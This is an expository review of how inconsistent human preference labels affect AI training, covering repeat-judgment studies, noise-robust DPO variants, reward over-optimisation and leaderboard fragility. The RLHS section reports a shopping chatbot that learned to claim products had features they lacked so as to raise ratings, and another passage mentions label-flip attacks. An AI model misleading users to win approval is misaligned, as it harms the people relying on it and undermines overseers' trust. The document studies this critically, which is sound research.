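Suppose a person has a settled preference between two options and reports the wrong one with probability $e$, independently each time. Two answers then differ with probability

$$2e(1-e).$$

An error rate of 10% therefore means that 18% of answers change. Conversely, if 32% of answers change, the error rate is 20%.

A changed answer can have several causes. Inattentive people should make mistakes on easy questions as well as hard ones. People who have changed their minds should give the new answer again when asked a third time. If the change came from independent errors instead, the third answer would match the second only half the time, whatever the error rate, because "A then B" is as likely as "B then A". People who build a preference on the spot should change their answers most often when the options are close, and rewording the question may also change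 their answers. People with no preference should repeat their answers no more often than chance.

Repeated measurements don't reveal a mistake that a person makes every time. An annotator who always favours the longer response will look reliable, and so will one who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

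### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers ran into this problem long before AI developers did. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

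The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. One sign is that people may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found the same pattern in moral judgment. Across six studies with 719 people, which act people judged more moral could depend on how the researchers asked. The same annotators might therefore give opposite rankings to a developer who collects ratings and one who collects comparisons.

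A non-attitude adds something close to random error, while a constructed preference can cause systematic error if everyone saw the same wording.

### Moral choices repeated over days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time. In the larger of two studies, 82 people took part and 52 gave enough answers to include.

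People made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three pairs with an obvious answer, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Consistency on the controversial pairs varied widely from person to person. On each one, between 15 and 23 people always made the same choice, while three or four split their answers almost evenly.

Inattention doesn't explain this inconsistency well. Excluding quick answers did not make people look more consistent, and people took longer when they went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair). On controversial pairs, people changed their answers more often when the researchers estimated that they valued the two patients about equally.

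Boerstler and colleagues argue that such instability makes a narrow majority hard to trust. On one pair, 52.9% of all answers favoured patient A, and people departed from their usual choice 14% of the time. If both groups erred equally often, about 54% of people really preferred A, and the errors only narrowed the lead. But the same figures would arise if 45% preferred A and erred 7% of the time, while the 55% who preferred B erred 20% of the time. In that case, the errors would have reversed the majority. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so researchers would need to report a separate rate for each group to tell the cases apart.

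The study also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. Two session models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs. Models of two different people, each fitted to all of one person's sessions, agreed on 73%. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because models fitted to a single session contain more fitting error. Even for a simulated participant who followed fixed rules perfectly, the session models agreed only 89% of the time.

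Lasting changes of mind seem to explain few reversals. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, and repeated them six to eight days later. The two ratings, made on a seven-point scale, had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.44 to 0.82 for other moral questionnaires. People switched sides on 14% of judgments, and more than half of the participants switched at least once. The average switch was 3.6 points, so many were more than small shifts around the midpoint.

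In a third round with 241 people, the odds of switching were about five times as high for judgments that had already switched once. Lasting changes of mind would have produced the opposite pattern. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the switches.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. These people changed their answers to repeated pairs around 6–20% of the time, and more often on difficult pairs. Some also relied on fewer patient features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should arguably follow the later answers only in the second case, but researchers can't tell which it was from the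 choices alone.

The study found larger shifts in the estimated values of its least stable participants. This is weak evidence that their values changed, because noisy answers alone would make the estimates jump from session to session. The measure of change also adds up every jump, so it can only grow. A better sign of drift is that models of these people made more errors the further ahead they predicted. This pattern held for three of the four sessions used for training.

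### Annotators judging AI responses

People may be even less stable when they judge chatbot responses, although the evidence is thin. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If every comparison was equally hard, that implies an error rate of 20% per answer.

Agreement was 74% when people had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". This fits the pattern in the kidney studies, but the two groups contained only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the gap could be chance. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" comparisons. That removes many errors, but it also discards the close calls, which show most clearly how a person weighs one consideration against another.

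Some annotators agree with themselves much better than with one another. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original, even with the responses in reverse order. But agreement between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators probably had different but steady ideas of what makes two texts similar, although the data would look noisy if judged only by agreement between annotators.

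*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) therefore recommends checking annotators against their own earlier answers instead of an expert's. This helps most when opinion is evenly split, because even a careful annotator will then often disagree with the expert.

Hesitation may also be a useful warning. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read two responses before choosing one. Annotators who disagreed with each other were more likely to go back and forth between the responses, while those who agreed were more likely to re-read the text. The study found no bias towards the first or second response.

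Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting people's reasons to find out why their answers change. But people can give reasons for choices they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 people. In 200 trials, researchers secretly swapped the response a person had chosen for the one they had rejected, and some people then justified the rejected response. Even participants who described the trick afterwards had missed most of their own swaps. Still, missing a swap doesn't prove that someone had no preference, because some people who missed one gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

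### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked with chatbots, often about values or controversial topics, and rated the responses from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline cases.

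Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. One person in PRISM saw the same exchange three times, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

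The totals overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In most of the others, the annotator may have liked one response better than the other.

A check in the paper's appendix points to the same problem. It covers 43,933 pairs instead of 683 at the same similarity threshold of 0.9, and 55% of them are inconsistent. The rate stays between 54% and 55% as the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1. If people were reacting to small differences between prompts, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike.

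Even the identical exchanges may not have been rated at different times. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that after the first turn of a conversation, PRISM participants rated two responses from the same model at every turn. The model could have produced the same text twice, and the person would then have rated both copies together. Scoring one 50 and the other 100 would still be an error, but it would be better evidence of carelessness with the rating scale than of a change of opinion.

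Each person in PluriHarms rated each prompt only once. A lower similarity threshold of 0.7 produced seven pairs of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. The other three were the same request in different words. On those three, 29% of paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. The three pairs account for only about a third of the 240 inconsistencies.

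When many people rated two versions of a question very differently, the average sometimes barely changed. For two differently worded questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. For two requests about manipulating a nuclear reactor, the averages were 80 and 65, and one person gave ratings of 100 and 0. More annotators would not remove the gap between those averages. The wording may have biased people, or they may have seen a real difference between the requests, since one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power output.

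To find out why people were inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues classified by hand the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They labelled 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement problems such as a misread response, and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. For example, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

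The labels depended partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could have a stable preference about the content. They labeled all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the four exchanges about contested values. The sample therefore gives little support to the paper's broader concern that people lack real preferences about values. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude can look the same as a very unstable constructed preference. They also note that studying only inconsistent cases can't show how common either is.

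### Whether to remove inconsistent annotators

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Without repeated prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues had to measure consistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random groups of prompts rated by the same person. On this measure, someone who rates everything about burglary as harmful and everything about cooking as harmless looks more consistent than someone who distinguishes a question about how locks work from a request for help with a break-in, even though the second person may have read more carefully.

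To see how filtering annotators by consistency affects the verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted ratings above 50 as votes for "harmful". Removing the less consistent half of annotators before drawing changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The reported 18.6% matches the sum of the two, 28 of 150.

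Removing annotators at random would also change some verdicts. If 52 out of 100 people consider a prompt harmful, a random half of them will have the opposite majority about 27% of the time. A fair test would compare the filter with random removal, especially in a dataset designed to contain borderline prompts.

It is also unclear whether the filter removes errors or people with different views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter does not seem to remove any particular group disproportionately. But inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with a person's average harm rating, so removing inconsistent annotators mostly removes lenient ones. Li and colleagues found that annotators who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower harm ratings, although personal traits explained only about 2% of the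 variation. Some leniency may therefore reflect people's outlook instead of carelessness.

Ratings of clearly harmless prompts could help to distinguish careless people from lenient ones. Careless answers tend to drift towards the middle of the scale, so careless people should rate harmless prompts too high and harmful prompts too low. Lenient people should give lower ratings to both.

Filtering is meant to remove answers that have no preference behind them and so contain no information about values. If those answers are random, removing them helps only modestly. When a fifth of annotators answer at random, for example, removing them improves a majority vote about as much as collecting 25% more answers. If the filter instead removes people who sincerely see less harm, it changes whose values the result represents, and collecting more answers with the same filter can't correct that. Ghafouri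 and colleagues recommend excluding only non-attitudes, and improving the questions when people construct their preferences or misunderstand the task. They leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

They also respond to the objection that a noise model with separate settings for each annotator could handle inconsistency. They answer that no such model can recover a preference that doesn't exist, and that a lean towards leniency is not symmetric noise. The first point is sound, but the second relies on their indirect measure of consistency. They respond to the objection that annotators are merely inattentive by arguing that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content, which agrees with the kidney studies. Errors average out in large datasets only if they are random.

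Human ratings may also matter less as developers train models on tasks that computers can check. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that safety training and personalisation still depend on these ratings. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are or how much they affect trained models.

The last objection is cost. They estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Even 20 repeats are too few to judge an individual reliably, because someone who would agree with themselves 80% of the time in the long run can easily score 70% or 90%. But all 500 repeats together would be enough to estimate the average rate of self-agreement across the dataset to within about four percentage points. A small repeat sample is therefore better for measuring error rates on a type of question, or in a large group,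 than for deciding which annotators to exclude.

### How well the noise models fit

The table gives the results on a common scale, the estimated share of answers that go against a person's usual choice. The estimates in the last two rows are based on the assumption that every answer has the same chance of error.

| Study | People | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, obvious kidney choices | 52 | 1% or less |
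| Boerstler and colleagues, controversial kidney choices | 52 | 12–14% |
| Keswani and colleagues, kidney choices | 404 | 6–20% |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, sacrificial dilemmas | 288 | 8% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, chatbot responses | 10 | 20% |

If these errors were purely random, a manageable number of extra answers would make up for them. A majority vote would need about 1.4 times as many answers at an error rate of 8%, and 2.8 times as many at 20%.

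The uniform replacement model fits poorly because it assumes that random answers are equally likely on every question, but people in the kidney study changed their answers at least twelve times as often on controversial pairs as on obvious ones. The Bradley-Terry model correctly predicts that people err most on close calls. The Mallows model makes a similar prediction about neighbouring options in a ranking, but no one in these studies repeated a full ranking.

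People differed in how consistently they answered, contrary to a common assumption. On the same kidney pair, some people always made the same choice and others chose almost at random. In the larger kidney study, a model trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. A reward model fitted to their pooled answers would therefore give some people more influence than others.

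The assumption that errors have no preferred direction holds only in some cases. The software questions produced large individual differences with almost no change in the average, but the reactor requests moved the average by 15 points. Repeating a question in the same words would not reveal such a shift. To detect it, researchers need to change the wording, order or format between rounds and check whether people's answers move in the same direction.

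## Training experiments with corrupted preference labels

The small repeat study of chatbot comparisons implied that people give the wrong answer about a fifth of the time. To measure how such errors affect a model, researchers take labels they treat as correct, reverse ("flip") a known share of them and train on the result. Most of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO) and report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to another model's.

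### Uniform flips

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early experiment with corrupted preference labels in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a language model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and, separately, to act as a helpful assistant. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct, both when labelling the training pairs and when judging the results.

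When the noise rate was below 30%, a ten-point increase in noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise and made it worse only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

The steeper loss at high noise fits the earlier arithmetic of majority voting. There, the amount of data needed to cancel random flips grows faster as the flip rate rises, reaching 100 times the original at 45%, but the dataset in these experiments stayed the same size.

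Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot responses. They compared each trained model with one trained on the original labels. The win rate of plain DPO fell from 50% with no labels flipped to 46% with 10% flipped, 42% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

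### Errors on close calls

Gao and colleagues imitated people's tendency to err on close calls by using a Bradley-Terry judge and, separately, by adding random error to the true scores before comparing them. At the same overall noise rate, both methods did about as much harm as flipping every label with equal probability.

This is surprising, because confusing two nearly equal responses should do little harm. Part of the reason may be that a win rate counts a slightly worse response as a full loss.

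The kind of error made more difference to whether filtering the data helped. Gao and colleagues removed every pair whose true scores were so close that a Bradley-Terry judge would pick the better response less than 80% of the time. This improved the results for both kinds of close-call error, even though it discarded more than half of the data. It did not help with uniform flips, which were just as common among the remaining pairs. The filter also relied on the true scores, which a developer would have to estimate. Keeping the model closer to its starting point, another common precaution, did not help with any kind of error.

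### Errors concentrated in one kind of comparison

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, made label errors depend on features of the two responses, such as their length. They reversed every label in the affected region of the data, so the labels there consistently favored the wrong response.

One of their datasets, HH_Golden, is a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 rewrote many of the preferred responses. The table gives results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, in percent. Accuracy is the share of unaltered test pairs that the model orders correctly, and the win rates compare the trained model with the same model before preference training.

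| Share of labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, accuracy | 99 | 94 | 84 | 73 | 59 |
| DPO, win rate | 87 | 34 | 30 | 21 | 27 |
| Loss corrected for one flip rate, win rate | 77 | 83 | 54 | 58 | 54 |
| Label smoothing, win rate | 88 | 57 | 62 | 38 | 49 |
| Flip rate estimated for each pair, win rate | 89 | 89 | 83 | 88 | 79 |

Reversing a tenth of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy by only five points but its win rate by 53 points. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the damage. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, reversing 40% of the labels lowered accuracy to 52%, barely better than guessing, but the model still won 64% of comparisons with its starting point.

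The method in the last row estimates each pair's flip probability from the lengths of the responses. It had an advantage in this test because the researchers generated the errors with the same type of formula, though theirs used more features. The method also assumes that a preference that reverses for long responses is an error. If people really wanted different things from long and short responses, the method could remove part of what they wanted.

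### A loss that corrects for a known error rate

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived a training loss that cancels, on average, the effect of preference labels flipped at a uniform rate. They assumed that this rate is known and below one half.

The corrected loss multiplies the loss for the recorded order by $1-\varepsilon$, subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the loss for the opposite order, and divides by $1-2\varepsilon$. A correct label, which occurs with probability $1-\varepsilon$, therefore contributes

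$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L_A - \varepsilon L_B}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

and a flipped label, which occurs with probability $\varepsilon$, contributes

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L_B - \varepsilon L_A}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Weighting the two by their probabilities makes the $L_B$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L_A = L_A,$$

because $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. The expected loss is the one that correct labels would have given.

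In the first section's example, a reward model scores A 3 points above B, so $L_A$ is 0.05 and $L_B$ is 3.05. If annotators flip 20% of labels, the ordinary loss averages 0.65. Under the correction, a correct label contributes −0.95 and a flipped one 4.05, so the average is 0.05, the same as with no flipped labels. These two values are further apart than $L_A$ and $L_B$, which makes training noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the method needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO does with correct labels, the same factor as for majority voting.

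### When the assumed rate is wrong

If a share $s$ of recorded answers favours A and the developer assumes a flip rate $\hat\varepsilon$, the corrected fit behaves as if the share were

$$\frac{s-\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer the short response, and errors in 10% of answers reduce its recorded share to 58%. Correcting for an assumed error rate of 10% recovers the 60%, while assuming 20% gives 63%. The short response wins in each case, so assuming the wrong rate changes only the size of its lead.

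Overestimating the flip rate can do more damage on clear-cut pairs. If 85% of answers favour A and the developer assumes that 20% were flipped, the formula puts the true share favouring A at 108%. No reward difference can match that, so fitting increases the difference without limit. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the corrected loss had a relative error of 0.445 when the data contained no flips, versus 0.162 for the ordinary loss.

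Correcting everyone's answers with a single error rate can also strengthen a wrong result when some people err more than others. In the earlier example of two groups with unequal noise, *x* gets 55% of the answers although only 40% of people prefer it. The average error rate is 17%, and correcting for it raises *x* to 58%. Recovering the 40% would require a separate rate for each group.

The same happens when the errors all go in one direction. In the length-bias example, correcting for the 12% of wrong answers moves the short response's share from 48% to 47%, further from the true 60%.

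Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds $\varepsilon$ times the loss for the opposite order instead of subtracting it, and has no division step. On average, this has the same effect as randomly flipping a further share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, so a recorded 58% would become 56%. It is meant to keep the model from becoming too confident in any single label, but it does not recover the true margin.

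### How the remedies performed

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their corrected loss on GPT2-large, an older language model that they trained to write positive film reviews. With 40% of 10,000 labels flipped, the average sentiment score was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.99 for the corrected loss, which matched the score for DPO with correct labels.

Later tests were less favourable to the corrected loss. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, used the same task, model and flip rate, but trained for three passes over the data instead of about one and a half. The corrected loss scored below their own method, which reached 0.94. On multilingual conversations with 40% of labels flipped, the corrected loss did slightly worse than plain DPO in both an 8-billion and a 12-billion-parameter model.

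Longer training may be part of the reason. The proof averages over all the labels a pair could have received, but each pair in these datasets has only one. As the model favours the recorded response more strongly, the ordinary loss levels off near zero while the corrected loss keeps falling, even if the label was flipped. A model that can memorise its training data may therefore learn flipped labels more thoroughly with the corrected loss.

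Luo and colleagues compared several methods on UltraFeedback, supplying the true flip rate to both the corrected loss and label smoothing. The figures are percentage win rates against DPO trained on the original labels.

| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Corrected loss | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
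| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Their simulations help explain the modest gain from the corrected loss. Across flip rates from 10% to 40%, the correction cut the relative error of the estimated preferences from 0.63 to 0.41. But the error in their direction, which determines how the model ranks responses, was 0.38 with or without the correction, compared with 0.15 for correct labels. The correction restores the size of the differences that flips shrink, but does not recover the information that flips destroy. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the direction error rose to 0.59, whether or not the loss was corrected.

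The last two methods in the table adjust individual labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each label as partly correct, partly reversed and partly uninformative, in proportions that depend on how closely the label matches the ranking given by the model being trained. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives full weight to labels that match the model's ranking and less weight to those that strongly contradict it.

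Both methods kept their win rates up without reliably finding the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues calculated that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than random corrections would have. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged had not been flipped. Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own test, where a flipped label received a higher "reversed" weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers had flipped no labels. Either UltraFeedback already contained many errors, or the methods improve training for reasons unrelated to flipped labels.

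Luo and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably tell from a single answer whether its label was flipped, even with exact knowledge of the true preferences. If people choose the better response in a pair 73% of the time, and flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong 27% of the time. Finding every flip among 20,000 comparisons would require pairs so clear that annotators would choose the worse response only about once in 20,000 answers.

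Dr. DPO, a version of distributionally robust training, gives more weight to labels to which the model already assigns high probability. On the multilingual conversations, it won 61% of comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 58% for DPO and 63% for the method of Fujisawa and colleagues. It did worse in Cho and colleagues' test with uniform flips, where its win rate fell from 51% to 34% as the flip rate rose from 5% to 30%. In the same test, a method that repeatedly filters out suspicious pairs stayed between 55% and 65%. The test used only 80 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

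Filtering worked less well against the concentrated errors that Xu and colleagues studied. On HH_Golden, the same filtering method's win rate fell from 81% to 54% as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 20%. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) finds that a correction for random flips can also fail when an attacker chooses which labels to reverse, and that distributionally robust weighting can favour the corrupted labels.

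Fujisawa and colleagues' method goes further than Dr. DPO and almost ignores any label that records a choice the model rates as very unlikely. In DPO, such a label gets nearly full weight in training updates. If the model gives the recorded choice a 1% probability, the new loss multiplies that weight by $0.01^2$, or one in 10,000. Sincere but unusual views also lose their influence, as they do under Liu and Moitra's filter for outlying ballots.

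### Choosing the most overrated response

Once a reward model contains errors, optimisation tends to select them. Suppose $m$ responses are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The top score then overstates its response's true value by an average of at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}.$$

To see why, let $M$ be the largest error and $t$ any positive number. Since $e^{tM}$ is at most the sum of the corresponding terms for all $m$ errors, its average is at most $m\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and using Jensen's inequality shows that the average of $M$ is at most $\ln m/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln m}/\sigma$, where it equals the bound, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$.

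Suppose 100 responses are all worth 5 points and $\sigma = 1$. The bound on the overstatement is 3.0 and the actual average is 2.5, so the winner appears to be worth 7.5 points on average even though it is no better than the rest. Flipped labels increase $\sigma$, which increases the overstatement. By the error bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, a 20% flip rate increases the estimation error by a factor of about 1.7, which would raise an overstatement of 2.5 points to about 4.2.

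Random error of this kind reduces the gain from selection but doesn't make the selected response worse than average. If the responses also differ in true value by a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 appears to be 3.5 points above average, but its true value is 1.8 points above. With perfect scores, the selected response would be 2.5 points above average.

Optimisation does harm when the reward model overrates bad responses. Suppose one response in a hundred contains an appealing false promise, and the reward model scores it above every honest response. If the system picks the highest-scoring of 10 random responses, its pick contains such a promise 10% of the time. This rises to 63% with 100 responses and 99% with 500. An error that hardly affects the reward model's average accuracy can therefore determine almost everything the system produces.

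Researchers call the resulting loss of quality "reward over-optimisation". *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton as evidence that over-optimisation can degrade a model's performance.

### Feedback based on wrong forecasts

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of failure in a chatbot that gives shopping advice. An evaluator who rates the advice at the end of the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's claims influence that prediction.

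In the experiments, a shopper chose among three products with hidden features, such as televisions that might or might not have 8K resolution. A larger language model played the shopper and compared the chatbot's answers. The true benefit was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the shopper's requirement. If the product met the requirement, the benefit was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

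As training continued, shoppers' satisfaction rose while the true benefit fell below zero, so the advice left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers then changed one step so that, before comparing answers, the evaluator saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase. Satisfaction and true benefit now rose together, and the chatbot admitted when no product met the requirement.

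They then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, so collecting more first ratings would not have revealed the problem. The chatbot's answers caused the errors, which became more common as it learned what pleased evaluators, whereas with uniform flips the error rate is fixed before training begins.

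Simulated outcomes can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting what it says. The outcome of the shopping task is also easy to check, whereas the consequences of advice about a career or a political question may take years to appear, and people may disagree about whether they are good.

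### Labels assumed to be correct

Most of these experiments treat the original labels as correct, though some may already be wrong. If 20% are wrong and a researcher flips a random 30% of all labels, the total error rate is 38%, close to the level at which Gao and colleagues found that damage accelerates. The baseline model, trained on the "clean" labels, has also learned from the original errors.

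In UltraFeedback, a language model gave the original ratings, and in several of these studies a reward model or another language model judged the results. Such experiments show how well a method recovers one model's judgments, and that model's errors may be quite unlike people's.

Two studies suggest that about a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data are questionable. Fujisawa and colleagues estimated a noise rate of 25%. When they removed the labels their method flagged, every training method they tried improved, and plain DPO on the filtered data outperformed their own method on the full data. Revel and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the dataset still contradicted 26% of the dataset's labels.

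The two figures support each other less than they seem to, because both count labels that a trained model disagrees with. If the population split 74 to 26 on every question, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would contradict 26% of the labels even if nobody had made a mistake. The 25% estimate also depends on a setting in the method. In a test with a known flip rate of 40%, different values of that setting gave estimates from 24% to 44%.

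The flagged labels also share features that suggest carelessness is not the only cause. Fujisawa and colleagues often found harmful requests where both responses gave information a chatbot should have withheld, so neither was a good answer. Revel and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the same data. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched that label both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model contradicted it both times. The human labels may be wrong in those pairs, or the two models may apply a similar standard of helpfulness that differs from the annotators' standard.

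None of these experiments includes people whose true preferences differ. In a dataset with one label per pair, such differences look the same as flipped labels. If 30% of people sincerely disagreed with the majority, a method that does well in these tests by restoring the majority's answer would remove their preferences from training.

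## Evidence from chatbot leaderboards and public consultations

In systems already in use, nobody knows which judgments are wrong, but researchers can delete or reverse a few and see whether the result changes. They have done this most thoroughly for chatbot leaderboards.

### How two votes can change the leader

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, much as developers do when training a reward model, and ranks the models by score. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the ranking.

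Nobody could try every subset of 57,477 votes, so they estimated how much each vote matters. As with reward models, the fit must predict as many wins for each model as the data contain, so deleting a vote makes the model's score move. Let $p$ be the chance of winning that the fit gave the model in this vote, and let $y$ be 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. Ignoring the smaller changes in other models' scores, the deletion raises its score by about

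$$\frac{p-y}{\sum p(1-p)},$$

where the sum runs over all the model's comparisons.

A loss to an equal opponent contributes 0.5 to the numerator, and a loss with a fitted probability of 5% contributes 0.95, so the most influential votes are upsets. Huang and colleagues deleted the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. Every change they report therefore occurs when those votes are removed, although their search may have missed a smaller set with the same effect.

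Deleting two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a far weaker model. The researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which judged that a typical user would prefer the GPT-4 answer in both cases. The voters may have made a mistake or wanted a simpler answer.

| Leaderboard | Judges | Deletions that change the leader | Share of votes |
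|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

For MT-bench, 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students, compared six models on 80 questions designed to distinguish between models. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the careful questions made it more robust. Their figures suggest that the questions and the choice of models mattered more than the experts, because MT-bench is also fairly robust with a language model as the judge, while Chatbot Arena is fragile with either kind of judge. Arena's Expert leaderboard doesn't show whether expert voters make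 rankings more robust, because it selects the most expert-level 5.5% of prompts but doesn't select voters by expertise.

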